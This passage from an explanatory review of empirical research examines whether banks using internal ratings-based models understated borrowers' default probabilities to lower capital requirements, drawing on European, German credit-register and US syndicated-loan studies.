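Banks chose whether and when to apply for approval. A bank that expected a large saving had reason to apply early and might have rearranged its loans first. According to a VoxEU column on the corporate lending study, the IRB approach also seems to have been more common in countries where a few banks dominated the market or the banking sector was large relative to the economy, which left banks better placed to lobby their supervisors.

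Mariathasan and Merrouche tried two corrections. The first estimated how likely each bank was to adopt the IRB approach, in a wider sample that included non-adopters, and made the effect slightly smaller. The second used the date by which national law provided for the first approvals, which no single bank was likely to control, and made it slightly larger. Neither change was statistically significant.

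The financial crisis is harder to rule out as an explanation, because every approval in the sample came between 2007 and 2010. Adjusting for the calendar year removes any effect the crisis had on all banks alike, and some tests also let its effect differ between countries. But a bank hit harder than others in its country might have cut risky lending and bought government bonds in the same year its supervisor approved its models. Its accounts would then show the average risk weight falling on approval because of the crisis.

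### Risk weights and market measures of risk

Share prices can be used to estimate a bank's risk without relying on its own models. *The Risk Sensitivity of Capital Requirements* (Vallascas and Hagendorff, 2013) used them to estimate asset volatility, which is how much the value of a bank's assets fluctuates over a year. Shareholders own only what is left after the bank's debts, so its shares fluctuate far more in percentage terms than its assets. If the shares make up 7% of the bank's total value and have a yearly volatility of 30%, its asset volatility is roughly 2.1%. An option-pricing model gives a more exact figure.

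Vallascas and Hagendorff studied 246 large listed banks in 41 countries between 2000 and 2010. Asset volatility averaged 2.1% in the safer half of the observations and 6.2% in the riskier half, but the average risk weight rose only from 60.1% to 69.9%. With a minimum capital ratio of 8%, the safer banks needed 4.8 of capital per 100 of assets and the riskier ones 5.6. The requirement would have had to nearly triple to cover the same number of standard deviations of losses. Vallascas and Hagendorff accept that risk weights shouldn't follow market volatility exactly, since much of it is outside a bank's control, but they consider the actual link far too weak.

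Most of this evidence is about the old rules, though. Banks used the IRB approach in only about 9% of the observations. In most of the others, regulators had fixed the weights under Basel I, so banks had no reported default probabilities to understate. The same caution applies to the finding that, before 2008, banks with more capital above the minimum had lower risk weights for a given volatility, because they could have chosen assets whose official weights were low for their risk. The finding is also partly arithmetic, because lower risk-weighted assets raise the capital ratio.

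For safe banks, with an asset volatility of 1%, adopting the IRB approach was associated with a 2.8 percentage point lower average risk weight. For risky banks, with a volatility of 5%, the difference was 0.1 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. One might expect risky banks' weights to rise if the models had only improved measurement, although many fairly risky loans would not have received higher weights even with accurate PDs, because IRB weights exceeded Basel I weights only above a PD of about 1.3%.

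*Risk and Risk Weights* (Korsgaard, 2019), a working paper from Denmark's central bank, argues that risk weights follow risk much better than Vallascas and Hagendorff found. Its main criticism is that they held constant factors such as the bank's profitability, its funding and its previous year's average risk weight. Risk weights change slowly, so last year's figure already reflects most of the effect of asset risk.

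In one typical version of the published estimates, an extra percentage point of asset volatility raises the average risk weight by 0.427 points in the same year, and 80.8% of any change carries over to the next year. If volatility stays higher, the effect builds up to 0.427 / (1 − 0.808), or 2.2 points. A lasting five-point rise in volatility would therefore increase required capital by about 0.9 per 100 of assets, compared with the 0.17 that Vallascas and Hagendorff report. Even 0.9 is small for a bank whose assets have become more than twice as volatile as the sample average.

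Korsgaard left out these adjustments and used a simpler volatility measure for 114 listed European banks from 2008 to 2018. A bank whose asset volatility was one point higher had an average risk weight about 7.5 points higher, and volatility explained about a third of the differences in risk weights between banks. The link was closest in the last three years, which is hard to reconcile with banks gradually adjusting their models to save more capital.

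However, for the same volatility, average risk weights were about 6 points lower at IRB banks than at banks on the standardised approach. They were also worse at predicting losses. At IRB banks, risk weights explained only an additional 6% of the variation in loan-loss provisions three years later, compared with 21% at standardised banks. Asset volatility explained 17% at IRB banks. Korsgaard doesn't conclude from the 6-point gap that banks were gaming the rules, because standardised weights are cruder and banks with the safest loans in each category gain most from switching. Still, if an IRB bank and a standardised bank report the same capital ratio, the IRB bank generally has less capital for the risk it takes.

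### Home markets and converging averages

*Do European banks manipulate risk weights?* (Barucci and Milani, 2018) uses more detailed data, from the checks that European authorities carried out before the European Central Bank took over supervision of the largest euro-area banks. The data describe 121 banks in 2013, after the worst of the financial crisis, and cover only loans that were not in default, separated by type of borrower and country. For a given default rate, a portfolio entirely under the IRB approach had an average risk weight 9 to 12 percentage points lower than one entirely under the standardised approach. The average across all portfolios was 44%.

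The reduction was 22 points in banks' home countries and 7 points abroad, where it was not statistically significant. It was also larger where supervisors were less independent of governments and banks. Barucci and Milani conclude that national supervisors were lenient towards their own banks. They reject faulty models as the explanation because banks have their best information at home, so honest errors should be smaller there.

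This is a stronger argument against honest error than the impaired-loan test, but the comparison between home and abroad combines all types of borrower. Barucci and Milani found lower IRB weights on loans to companies and households, but no reduction on loans to financial institutions. If banks lend relatively more to financial institutions abroad, the mix of borrowers explains part of the gap. The default rate is also an imperfect control, because it counts loans that have already failed, while the risk weights apply to loans that haven't.

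Barucci and Milani appear to contradict, on the role of capital, the earlier study by Mariathasan and Merrouche. They found that the IRB approach lowered risk weights by 17 points at well-capitalised banks and by 8 at less well-capitalised ones, and suggest that the results may differ because the studies cover different periods. The definition of capital seems to me a more likely reason. Barucci and Milani ranked banks by capital relative to risk-weighted assets, so a bank that understates its risk looks well capitalised. Mariathasan and Merrouche used capital relative to total assets, which risk weights don't affect. When Barucci and Milani included a similar unweighted ratio, banks with less capital reported lower risk weights, as in the earlier study.

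Böhnke, Ongena and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the roots of internal credit risk models*, studied 52 listed banks in 14 European countries and found that their average risk weights converged downwards after they adopted the IRB approach. More accurate models should have made the averages spread out, because banks in different countries face different risks. The banks seemed to understate risk most in high-risk countries. Böhnke and colleagues suggest that authorities may enforce strict capital rules only where doing so doesn't threaten a bank's survival. If so, supervision is weakest where banks have the most to gain from a low risk estimate.

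A bank's average risk weight still depends on both who its borrowers are and how it rates them, and even the detailed European data separate borrowers only into broad groups. A bank that replaced risky companies with safer ones inside its corporate portfolio would look the same in these data as one that kept its borrowers and lowered their estimated probabilities of default. Researchers need data on individual companies to distinguish the two.

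## The same borrowers under two sets of rules in Germany

The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, has data detailed enough to separate a bank's choice of borrowers from its ratings of them. Banks report every exposure of at least €1.5 million to its credit register each quarter. Since 2008 they have also reported each loan's PD, risk weight, collateral and losses, and whether it falls under the IRB or the standardised approach. In a 2022 *Journal of Finance* study, Behn and colleagues used this register to compare different banks' PDs for the same company in the same year, when a low PD reduced the capital required at one bank but not at another.

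### A rollout in stages

Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in the sample applied to use the IRB approach, but they were the largest and made about half of the loans. Each gave its supervisor a plan that divided its lending into portfolios, such as loans to small companies or to one industry, and set a timetable of at most five years for moving them to IRB. To move a portfolio, a bank had to show that it had used its model for that portfolio internally for at least three years. Supervisors took applications roughly in order of arrival and held back models they found unsatisfactory. After approval, the bank had to move every loan in the portfolio permanently.

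Portfolios waiting for approval stayed under the standardised approach, which gave the unsecured part of almost every company's loan a risk weight of 100%. Banks still had to report PDs for these loans because supervisors needed them to judge the models. So the same bank reported some PDs that determined its capital requirement and others that did not yet affect it.

Suppose that companies X and Y both borrow from banks A and B, and that the banks report these PDs (the numbers are invented):

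| | Bank A | Bank B | IRB compared with standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company X | 0.60% (IRB) | 1.00% (standardised) | 40% lower |
| Company Y | 1.60% (standardised) | 1.50% (IRB) | 6% lower |

Company X alone would give a misleading answer, because bank A is 20% more optimistic than bank B about every borrower. That optimism exaggerates the IRB gap for company X and hides most of it for company Y. With both companies, we can separate the 25% reduction in PDs due to the IRB approach from bank A's general optimism.

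Behn and colleagues did this for thousands of companies at once with a regression:

ln(PD) = company-by-year effect + bank-by-year effect + δ × IRB + loan characteristics + error

IRB equals 1 if the bank produced the PD under the IRB approach and 0 otherwise, so δ measures the difference the approach makes. The company-by-year effect controls for everything about a company in a given year, including its actual riskiness, its industry and any damage from the recession. The bank-by-year effect controls for whatever shifts all of one bank's PDs in a given year, such as cautious management or a bad crisis. The loan characteristics are the loan's size, its collateral and whether the bank is the company's main lender.

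These controls don't remove differences between portfolios inside one bank. If a bank's model for large companies was more optimistic than its model for small ones, and the bank moved large companies first, δ would include that difference even if capital didn't cause it.

The data contain 296,985 yearly observations from 2008 to 2012, all from the 45 IRB banks. In 50,798 of them, the company had at least one loan of each type in the same year, so these observations identify the same-company gap.

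### Reported PDs and actual defaults

Before comparing individual companies, one can simply check the PDs against the share of loans that defaulted over the following four quarters:

| Year | IRB: reported PD | IRB: defaults | Standardised: reported PD | Standardised: defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1.53% | 3.05% | 2.65% | 2.57% |
| 2009 | 1.93% | 2.89% | 2.92% | 2.48% |
| 2010 | 1.99% | 2.30% | 2.64% | 1.73% |
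| 2011 | 1.74% | 2.51% | 2.39% | 1.88% |
| 2012 | 1.60% | 2.13% | 2.37% | 1.93% |

The IRB loans had lower PDs than the standardised loans in every year, but more of them defaulted. Their PDs also underestimated defaults in every year, even after the German economy began to recover in 2009. Models based on past data should overestimate defaults in a recovery, as the PDs for standardised loans did.

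The standardised PDs are an imperfect benchmark, though. In 2010 they were 0.9 percentage points too high, while the IRB PDs were only 0.3 points too low, so most of that year's difference came from error in the standardised PDs. Banks might have exaggerated the risk of these loans to reassure the supervisor reviewing the model. In a 2015 draft, Behn and colleagues reply that this would only have delayed approval, because a model had to avoid both overpredicting and underpredicting defaults. Supervisors also told them they had seen no evidence of such exaggeration. The IRB PDs were also too low when compared directly with defaults, a test that does not depend on the standardised PDs.

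For the same company in the same year, IRB PDs were 29% lower than standardised ones. Adding the bank-by-year effects reduced the gap to 22%. The median PD in the sample was 0.38%. If that was too low by these percentages, the correct PD would have been 0.49% to 0.54%, and required capital would rise from 5.19 to between 5.85 and 6.09 per 100 of unsecured lending.

The average risk weight was 61.6% for standardised loans and 49.0% for IRB loans. Some of this difference was intentional, because regulators set the IRB formula to give slightly lower requirements to compensate banks for the cost of adopting it. To remove that part, Behn and colleagues put the default probabilities of the standardised loans through the IRB formula, which gave an average weight of 59.0%. The formula therefore accounts for 2.6 points of the difference, and lower reported risk accounts for the other 10. Some of those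 10 points reflect different borrowers and collateral. For the same company in the same year, with controls for the loan's terms, the difference was 5 to 7 points.

Banks did not lose less on the IRB loans, so actual losses don't justify the lower risk weights. Annual write-offs averaged 0.51% of IRB loans and 0.49% of standardised loans. For the same company, write-offs were about 0.1 percentage points higher on the IRB loan, but the difference is not statistically significant with all the controls. These are early figures, recorded when a loan defaults, and about a third of defaulted loans have no write-off recorded. After banks later made corrections to whole portfolios, final loss rates were 0.64 to 0.78 percentage points higher on IRB portfolios.

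Banks also charged higher interest on the IRB loans, 8.8% on average against 7.9%. This extra income could have absorbed some of the extra losses if the banks had kept it. But over the sample period the IRB banks paid out 40.0% of their profits to shareholders. The other German banks had an overall payout ratio of −6.2%, which means they kept all their profits and also raised outside capital. Those banks were mostly small and regional, so the IRB approach may not have caused the difference. Still, the payouts made high interest rates a poor substitute for the missing capital.

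### The loans that looked safest

Behn and colleagues sorted the IRB loans into four groups of equal number by reported PD, and calculated how much capital each group would have needed if banks had used actual default rates:

| Reported PD | Defaults as a multiple of reported PD | Capital per 100, from reported PDs | Capital per 100, from defaults | Extra capital needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | almost 10 | 1.9 | 6.1 | €24.4 billion |
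| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | 3.9 | 7.8 | €5.7 billion |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 | €3.4 billion |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | 13.5 | 14.3 | €1.2 billion |

In total, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more for the unsecured part of these loans than the €45.6 billion that their reported PDs implied, an increase of 76%.

About 70% of the shortfall came from the group with the lowest PDs. Its average reported PD was 0.06%, but 0.53% of its loans defaulted each year. With a PD of 0.06%, the IRB formula gives a default rate of 2.35% in the one-in-a-thousand year. Subtracting the PD and multiplying by the standard LGD of 45% gives 1.03%. Multiplying that by the maturity factor of 1.70 gives 1.75%, and the Committee's scaling factor of 1.06 brings the capital requirement to 1.86%. With a PD of 0.53%, the default rate in that year is 10.10%, and the same steps, with a lower maturity factor, give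 4.31%, 5.72% and finally 6.06%. The group also had the largest volume of unsecured loans, €580 billion out of about €1 trillion, so the difference of 4.2 percentage points came to a large sum.

Bad luck is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. Under the formula's assumptions, a large group of borrowers with a true PD of 0.06% would have a default rate of 0.53% or more in only about one year in fifty. The actual borrowers averaged 0.53% over five years, several of which fell in a recovery.

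However, sorting loans by reported PD exaggerates how much banks understated risk in the lowest group. If banks make unbiased errors, the loans with the lowest reported PDs will include many whose risk was underestimated, so defaults will exceed reported PDs. In the highest group, banks would on average have overestimated risk, so defaults should fall below reported PDs. But defaults exceeded reported PDs there too, by a factor of 1.2, so unbiased errors can't fully explain the results.

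The same-company comparison also suggests that the capital rules explain only part of the shortfall among the safest loans. IRB PDs for the safer half of companies were about 30% below standardised ones. Correcting a PD of 0.06% for that gap gives roughly 0.09%, still far below 0.53%. The two samples differ, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that banks were too optimistic about many safe-looking companies even when a low PD saved them no capital. The €34.7 billion is therefore an estimate of the missing capital, and the 22% to 29% gap is a better guide to how much banks changed their PDs in response to the rules.

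The €34.7 billion figure, which Behn and colleagues call a "back-of-the-envelope calculation", is rough for other reasons too. It relies on defaults from a period that began in a recession, and it applies the standard LGD to every loan, although banks on the advanced version estimated their own LGDs.

### Where a low PD saved the most

If banks understated risk in response to the capital rules, they should have understated it most where they gained most from doing so. Behn and colleagues tested this in three ways.

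The first test used the steepness of the risk-weight curve at low PDs. IRB PDs were 30% below standardised PDs for companies in the safer half of the sample and 12% below for those in the riskier half. The gap between the two halves remained when Behn and colleagues gave each bank separate effects for its IRB and standardised loans in each year. This addresses the main weakness of the basic comparison by removing any general tendency of a bank's IRB models to give lower PDs than its other models. It doesn't remove the difficulty of estimating PDs for companies that rarely default. Economists have also derived the opposite prediction from the same curve, so the result is weaker evidence about motive than its statistical strength suggests.

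Behn and colleagues ran a better test by comparing IRB loans to the same company in the same year from banks with different capital ratios. A bank whose ratio was five percentage points higher reported a probability of default (PD) about 10% higher for the same company. Banks with ratios below 9.9% substantially understated risk compared with actual defaults. The understatement shrank as capital ratios rose, and banks with ratios above 16.7% reported PDs higher than their actual default rates.

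The test uses the regulatory capital ratio, which rises when a bank understates risk. This makes understating banks look better capitalised and may have hidden part of the effect. But Behn and colleagues couldn't use bank-by-year effects here, because the capital ratio is a feature of the bank in that year. Weakly capitalised banks may also have had worse risk departments, and the test can't separate that from their stronger incentives to understate risk.

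The third test compared banks by how much they relied on lending for income. A bank that earns most of its income from interest gains more from a lower capital requirement on loans than one that earns a lot from fees and trading. For the same company, banks with a larger share of non-interest income reported higher PDs, as the incentive explanation predicts. The comparison is among large general-purpose banks, because the sample contained no pure investment banks.

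A bank twice as large reported a PD about 2% higher for the same company, so larger banks understated risk slightly less. Behn and colleagues had no firm prediction about size, because a large bank can afford more specialists in lowering risk weights but also has other ways to lower them, such as its LGD estimates or its trading models. Supervisors may also watch large banks more closely. The result doesn't support the idea that the most sophisticated banks abused the PD models most.

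Understatement was also smaller among the few companies with a rating from an outside agency. A supervisor can compare a bank's PD with such a rating, so an understated PD is easier to spot. But those companies are unusual in other ways, which may also explain the difference.

### New loans and existing customers

A bank could not change an approved model without permission, but it had some control over the model's inputs. A PD may depend partly on judgements about a company's management or its competitive position, and a loan officer who leaves out bad news about either will get a lower PD from the same formula. Loan officers could also override the model's result, although frequent overrides might lead the supervisor to demand a new model.

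To find out when the errors arose, Behn and colleagues compared IRB loans made in 2006, the year before the reform, with those made in 2007, the first year under it. In 2009, PDs fell short of default rates by 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points more for the 2007 loans than for the 2006 loans, and in 2010 by 0.9 to 1.0 points more. If this were because banks everywhere lent more carelessly in 2007, just before the financial crisis, the same pattern should appear among standardised loans, but Behn and colleagues found no significant difference there. This check is weak for 2009, because the estimate for standardised loans is too imprecise to exclude a difference of the same size. The 2010 estimate is more precise and largely excludes one.

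Banks don't seem to have lowered the PDs of existing customers as soon as their portfolio switched to the IRB approach, though that would have been the obvious way to save capital. Among customers who switched during the sample period, PDs did not change significantly, and the estimate with all controls makes an average fall of more than about 5% unlikely.

This result fits poorly with the incentive explanation. Behn and colleagues counted a customer as having switched only after the bank had made it another loan, which required a new assessment. So even when a bank reassessed an existing customer under the new rules, the PD stayed about the same. They suggest that a systematic fall in PDs right after a portfolio switched would have attracted the supervisor's attention, whereas a new customer has no earlier PD at that bank, so an understated one would not show up as a drop. That is plausible,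 and it matches the prediction that banks understate most where detection is least likely. But the explanation came after the result, and a bank that assessed its existing customers honestly would produce the same figures.

### Explanations without deliberate understatement

The same-company gap might reflect the order of approval rather than a change in how banks rated companies, if banks moved their most optimistic models to the IRB approach first. Behn and colleagues consider this unlikely because supervisors checked every model before approving it and banks eventually had to move all their portfolios. They also found that the IRB models were better at predicting which borrowers would default, but this is weak evidence because halving every PD would leave the ranking of borrowers unchanged. The difference between the 2006 and 2007 loans is better evidence, because an optimistic model should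 have understated the risk of both.

Banks may have understated risk more subtly, by choosing models that underestimated default risk for safe companies and overestimated it for risky ones. Such a model could predict the right number of defaults overall, and so pass a supervisor's check, while lowering required capital. This would explain why the understatement was greatest among safe companies, but not why the IRB PDs were also too low on average.

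Rigid rules could also have caused the errors. A bank may have known that an approved model was out of date but kept using it because changing it required permission. If so, banks with more freedom should have done better. Behn and colleagues compared the foundation version of the IRB approach with the advanced version, which gives banks more freedom. Loans under the advanced version tended to have lower risk weights and higher losses, so more freedom went with a worse match between risk weights and losses. But for PDs alone, the advanced version had the larger error in 2008, the two versions were similar in 2009, and the foundation version had the larger error from 2010 to 2012. Banks that could lower their LGDs may have had less need to lower their PDs. The extra freedom was over LGD and EAD, so the comparison doesn't directly test whether rigid PD models went out of date.

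The crisis is less likely to explain the low estimates here than in the studies of average risk weights. It could explain why estimated PDs were too low in 2008, but not why they remained too low through 2012, or why the same banks overestimated defaults on their standardised loans in most of those years.

Supervisors might have noticed the understatement and tolerated it, either because banks had influence over them or because they wanted to encourage lending and the move to internal models. Behn and colleagues doubt that this was deliberate policy, because central bankers later complained in speeches about the variation in risk weights. But those speeches date from 2013 and 2014, so they are weak evidence of what supervisors thought in 2007. Supervisors could also have simply missed the problem. They reviewed hundreds of models one at a time, with few defaults to judge each model by, and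 they didn't see the interest rates. Even if they did tolerate the low PDs, that would explain how banks got away with them but not why the PDs were low in the first place.

The most serious innocent explanation is a winner's curse. Suppose three banks honestly estimate a company's PD at 0.5%, 1% and 2%, and the true figure is 1%. Under the IRB approach they would need 5.57, 7.39 and 9.19 of capital for a loan of 100. The most optimistic bank needs the least capital and expects the smallest loss, so it can offer the lowest interest rate and is likely to win the customer. The credit register then records a PD of 0.5%, because only banks that lend to a company report on it. Under the old rules all three banks would have needed 8 of capital, so the most optimistic bank would have had a smaller advantage.

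Honest estimates differ enough for this to happen. Berg and Koziol (2017), in *An analysis of the consistency of banks' internal ratings*, studied 40 banks and 17,000 companies in the same German register and found that estimated probabilities of default for the same borrower varied widely. Only 5% of the variation came from some banks being consistently higher or lower than others, while the rest was specific to each bank's view of that borrower. Replacing each bank's risk weights with the average across banks would have changed the capital ratios of the ten largest banks by at most a tenth, or about one percentage point.

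These figures don't contradict the finding that IRB PDs were too low, because an error that all banks shared would not show up as a difference between them. They do suggest that most of the disagreement did not come from a few especially dishonest banks. The more banks disagree about individual companies, the stronger the winner's curse.

A winner's curse would produce larger errors on new loans, and it fits the lending data. After the reform, the IRB banks expanded their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, most of all to companies with low PDs. A winner's curse might also explain the result for weakly capitalised banks, since a bank short of capital has reason to lend only where its own model gives a low PD. Behn and colleagues accept that some of this may have happened, but they argue that it isn't the full explanation, mainly because interest rates on IRB loans were higher. A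 bank that won a customer by honestly underestimating the risk should have charged a low rate.

### What the interest rates reveal

In the abstract of the 2016 version, Behn and colleagues wrote that the higher interest rates suggest "that banks were aware of the higher risk". They don't mention interest rates in the 2021 abstract, but they still make the argument in the text. The interest rates are the study's most direct evidence of what the banks believed.

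The credit register doesn't record interest rates, so Behn and colleagues inferred them. They used the quarterly loan balances to work out when each loan began and how the company repaid it, and took the company's total interest payments from its annual accounts. With several years of data, they could solve for the rate on each loan. Suppose a company owes 60% of its debt to bank A and 40% to bank B in one year and pays 6.4% on average. The next year the shares are reversed and it pays 6.6%. The only pair of fixed rates that fits both years is 6% at bank A and 7% at bank B. The real calculation is harder because some loans have floating rates, so the researchers had to try every combination of fixed and floating.

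Small errors in the accounts can greatly change the calculated rates. If the second year's average were recorded as 6.8% instead of 6.6%, the calculated rates would be 5.6% and 7.6%, and the gap between the banks would double. Such errors should mostly cancel out over many companies unless they differ between IRB and standardised loans. Behn and colleagues had the actual rates for a small number of loans and found that their estimates closely matched those rates.

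The researchers could infer interest rates for only 11,759 observations, about 4% of the total, and only 1,677 of these allow a comparison of loans to the same company in the same year. Among these, interest rates on IRB loans were about 1 percentage point higher, or 2 points higher with the bank-by-year effects included.

But a difference in default risk can't justify a gap of that size. Both loans are to the same company, and cross-default clauses mean it will usually default on both or neither. With an LGD of 45%, a lender would have to believe the PD was 4.4 points higher to charge 2 points more for expected losses. The IRB loans must have differed in some other way, perhaps in their maturity or in how easily the company could borrow elsewhere.

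Market power is a particular concern, as Behn and colleagues acknowledge in their 2015 draft. Banks usually began with portfolios in which they lent a lot, because those had the most data. They may also have been able to charge more there, since a dominant lender faces less competition. Behn and colleagues respond that the understatement was greatest among safe companies even after controlling for all differences between a bank's IRB and standardised loans. That answers the concern about the PD result, but it doesn't show that the higher interest rates reflected risk.

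The same-company test is also too imprecise to show whether a bank believed its PD. At the median, the understatement was 0.11 to 0.16 percentage points of PD, which corresponds to only 0.05 to 0.07 points of interest. The standard error of the estimated difference in rates, which measures its typical random error, is 0.26 points without the bank-by-year effects and 0.53 points with them. So even if banks had fully believed their low PDs and priced loans accordingly, the effect would be too small for the test to detect.

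The evidence is stronger for whole portfolios. Average PDs were 0.86 percentage points lower on IRB loans than on standardised loans. If banks had priced loans according to reported risk, they would have charged about 0.4 points less for the IRB loans, but they charged 0.8 points more. Final losses on IRB portfolios were higher by a similar amount, 0.64 to 0.78 points, as one would expect if banks had recognised the risk and charged for it. Behn and colleagues also considered whether the higher rates compensated banks for holding loans that tend to default together in a downturn. If so, IRB loans should have defaulted unusually often in the recession and unusually rarely in the recovery, but they defaulted more often than standardised loans in both.

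So the banks probably had reason to know that their IRB portfolios were riskier than they reported, though market power could still explain some of the higher interest rates. It is much less clear that a loan officer who assigned a low PD to a particular company knew it was too low. Behn and colleagues say they are not accusing banks of outright fraud, and describe banks as having "optimized" their capital requirements. With recorded loan prices, researchers would not have to infer rates from company accounts, and they have such prices for large loans that several banks make together.

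## Different banks' estimates for the same loan or borrower

The banks in a syndicate share one loan, but each makes its own estimate of the borrower's PD. American supervisors review shared loans of $20 million or more under the Shared National Credit Program. In 2009 they began collecting PDs, LGDs and EADs every quarter from the banks that were adopting Basel II, to compare how different banks rated the same borrower.

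Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, concluded from these reports that banks with less capital gave lower PDs. They had reached the same conclusion in their 2014 staff report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which is the source of the detailed figures here. The data cover 15 very large banks, 14,870 loans and 7,569 borrowers from 2010 to 2013.

### Distance from the median

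For each loan in each quarter, Plosser and Santos subtracted the median reported PD from each bank's PD. If three banks report 0.8%, 1.0% and 1.5%, their deviations are −0.2, 0 and +0.5 percentage points. This removes the effects of the borrower's actual riskiness and the state of the economy, because all the banks are rating the same company at the same time.

Deviations from the median make the banks' disagreement look smaller than it is, because on average only 2.4 banks reported a PD for each loan. With two banks, the median lies halfway between their estimates. If one reports 1% and the other 2%, each is 0.5 percentage points from the median, although they are a full point apart.

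The most optimistic bank's PDs averaged 25% below the median across all its loans, and the most pessimistic bank's averaged 69% above it. In percentage points, banks ranged from 0.32 below the median to 0.47 above it.

A bank whose Tier 1 capital ratio was one percentage point lower reported a PD about 7 basis points lower for the same loan. That difference is about 3% of the average PD, which was 2.5%. The corresponding difference in Germany was similar, at about 2%.

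Plosser and Santos got nearly the same result with the Tier 1 gap, which is the difference between a bank's capital ratio and the ratio one would expect given its size, profitability and leverage, and whether it was foreign. When they averaged the deviations over each bank's whole portfolio, banks with a negative gap and banks with a positive gap were up to 100 basis points apart, but that figure compares the extremes. The estimated relationship is 73 basis points for a ten-point difference in the gap, which is about the full range in the data, and only 16 basis points for a difference of one standard deviation, or 2.2 points.

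The table shows how cuts of these sizes change the capital formula's result for a loan with a true PD of 1.5% and the sample's average LGD (35%) and maturity (three years).

| Reported PD | Risk weight | Capital for a loan of 100 | Capital saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50% | 87% | 6.97 | – |
| 1.34% (16 basis points lower) | 84% | 6.74 | 3% |
| 0.80% (70 basis points lower) | 71% | 5.67 | 19% |
| 0.50% (100 basis points lower) | 59% | 4.69 | 33% |

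Plosser and Santos report that the cut from 1.5% to 0.8% lowers the risk weight from about 90% to about 75%. They describe this as a 20% saving, although those rounded weights imply 17%. The 33% in their abstract applies to the most extreme banks. For most of the 15 banks, the saving linked to capital was probably a few per cent.

These banks also had Tier 1 capital ratios averaging 13.3%, far above the Basel II minimums of 4% for Tier 1 capital and 8% for total capital. If understatement rises steeply as a bank approaches its minimum, this sample would show little of that increase.

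### Larger, riskier and privately held borrowers

The link with capital was stronger for some loans than for others. The table shows how much lower a bank's PD was when its Tier 1 gap was one percentage point lower.

| Loans with the stronger link | Basis points | Comparison group | Basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest third of borrowers | 15 | Other borrowers | 2 |
| Loans the company has drawn on | 8 | Undrawn loans | 2 |
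| The bank's largest third of loans | 9 | Its smaller loans | 5 |
| Privately held companies | 8 | Publicly traded companies | 4 |

A lower PD saves more capital on a large loan than on a small one, and more on money the company has already borrowed than on an unused credit line. There is less public information about privately held companies, so their PDs depend more on the bank's judgement and a supervisor has less to check them against.

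Plosser and Santos had predicted the stronger link for risky borrowers from the flattening of the risk-weight curve. The result is less informative than it seems, because a bank that lowered every PD by 10% would produce a larger gap in percentage points for risky borrowers whatever its motive. It would take 0.05 points off a PD of 0.5% and 0.5 points off a PD of 5%. The German study could find the greatest understatement among safe companies because it measured proportions. Taking 30% off a PD of 0.2% lowers it by 0.06 points, while taking 12% off a PD of 2% lowers it by 0.24 points.

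### Other reasons for the link with capital

Reverse causality would work against the finding, as in Germany, because understating PDs raises a bank's reported capital ratio. Learning from losses should also produce the opposite pattern, because losses reduce a bank's capital and give it reason to raise its PDs.

Plosser and Santos dismiss poor skill as an explanation a little too quickly. They argue that incompetence should make PDs inaccurate rather than consistently low, but a weak risk department that relied on data from good years would consistently underestimate them.

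Risk appetite is a more serious alternative explanation. A bold bank might choose to hold little capital and also sincerely believe that its borrowers are safe. To test this, Plosser and Santos followed each bank over time. When a bank's Tier 1 ratio fell by one percentage point, its portfolio's PDs fell by about 5 basis points relative to other banks' PDs. When they compared different banks, a ratio one point lower was associated with PDs 7 or 8 basis points lower. Permanent differences in culture therefore explain some of the link but not most of it. This test doesn't rule out changes in risk appetite, though. A bank that becomes more cautious after a financial crisis might raise both its capital and its PDs.

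Banks also choose which loans to join. If a bank with little capital joins only when its own PD is low, its PDs will be below the median even if every bank reports honestly. Banks that joined fewer syndicates did report lower PDs, but adjusting for this hardly changed the link with capital. Plosser and Santos then looked only at lead banks, which arrange the loan, in the first quarter after it was made. A lead bank is less free to decline a loan because it has a relationship with the customer and has to keep a share to reassure the other lenders. The link was stronger for lead banks, at 11 basis points per percentage point of capital. But a lead bank must first win the customer, so the winner's curse remains possible.

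Selection also continues after the loan is made. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues (2026) studied American syndicated loans from 2014 to 2025 and found that banks with relatively high PDs were more likely to leave the syndicate over the following year. If banks short of capital were the quickest to leave loans they considered risky, the PDs on the loans they kept would look optimistic even without misreporting.

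### Low PDs that did not yet save capital

Before an American bank could use its own estimates, it had to complete a "parallel run", a trial period in which the older rules still determined its capital requirement. Firestone and Rezende wrote in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (October 2013) that no US bank had yet completed one. Plosser and Santos's data end in September 2013, so the PDs from the American banks in their sample had not yet lowered any bank's US capital requirement.

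The link with capital still appeared among these banks. When an American bank's Tier 1 ratio fell by one percentage point, its PDs fell by about 8 basis points relative to other banks'. The estimate was smaller and not statistically significant when Plosser and Santos used the Tier 1 gap instead. In slides on the same research, they report that the link held for trial-period banks and approved banks separately.

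They argue that a bank in the trial period already has reason to choose models that will later give it a low requirement, which is plausible because approval would fix the models in place. But if the benefit comes later, a bank's current shortage of capital is a weaker motive, and in Germany the PDs for portfolios awaiting approval were higher than later default rates. The American banks also knew that supervisors were collecting PDs from other members of the same syndicates, and the reporting inequality predicts less deliberate understatement where detection is this easy. Differences in risk appetite therefore seem a better explanation for the American results than for the German ones, though they don't explain why a bank's PDs moved with its capital over time.

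### What the loan prices add

If a bank believed its low PDs, its loan prices should have reflected them. Plosser and Santos matched 4,683 new loans to a commercial database that records each loan's spread, the interest the borrower pays above a benchmark rate. For each of the eight lead banks with enough loans, they estimated how closely the spread followed the bank's PD, after adjusting for loan features such as size, maturity and type.

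Banks with less capital charged more for each unit of risk they reported. When a bank's Tier 1 gap was one point lower, its spread per percentage point of PD was 23 basis points higher at a PD of 0.25% and 12 basis points higher at a PD of 2%. But if two banks charge a company the same spread and one reports half the other's PD, that bank will appear to charge twice as much per unit of risk. Plosser and Santos acknowledge that their result mostly follows from the low PDs they had already found.

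Their second, more useful result is that PDs and the other loan features together explained less of the variation in spreads at banks with less capital, by about 3 percentage points for each point of the Tier 1 gap. If a less cautious bank believed its own PDs, its prices should follow them as closely as a cautious bank's do, so the weaker connection suggests that the reported PDs left something out.

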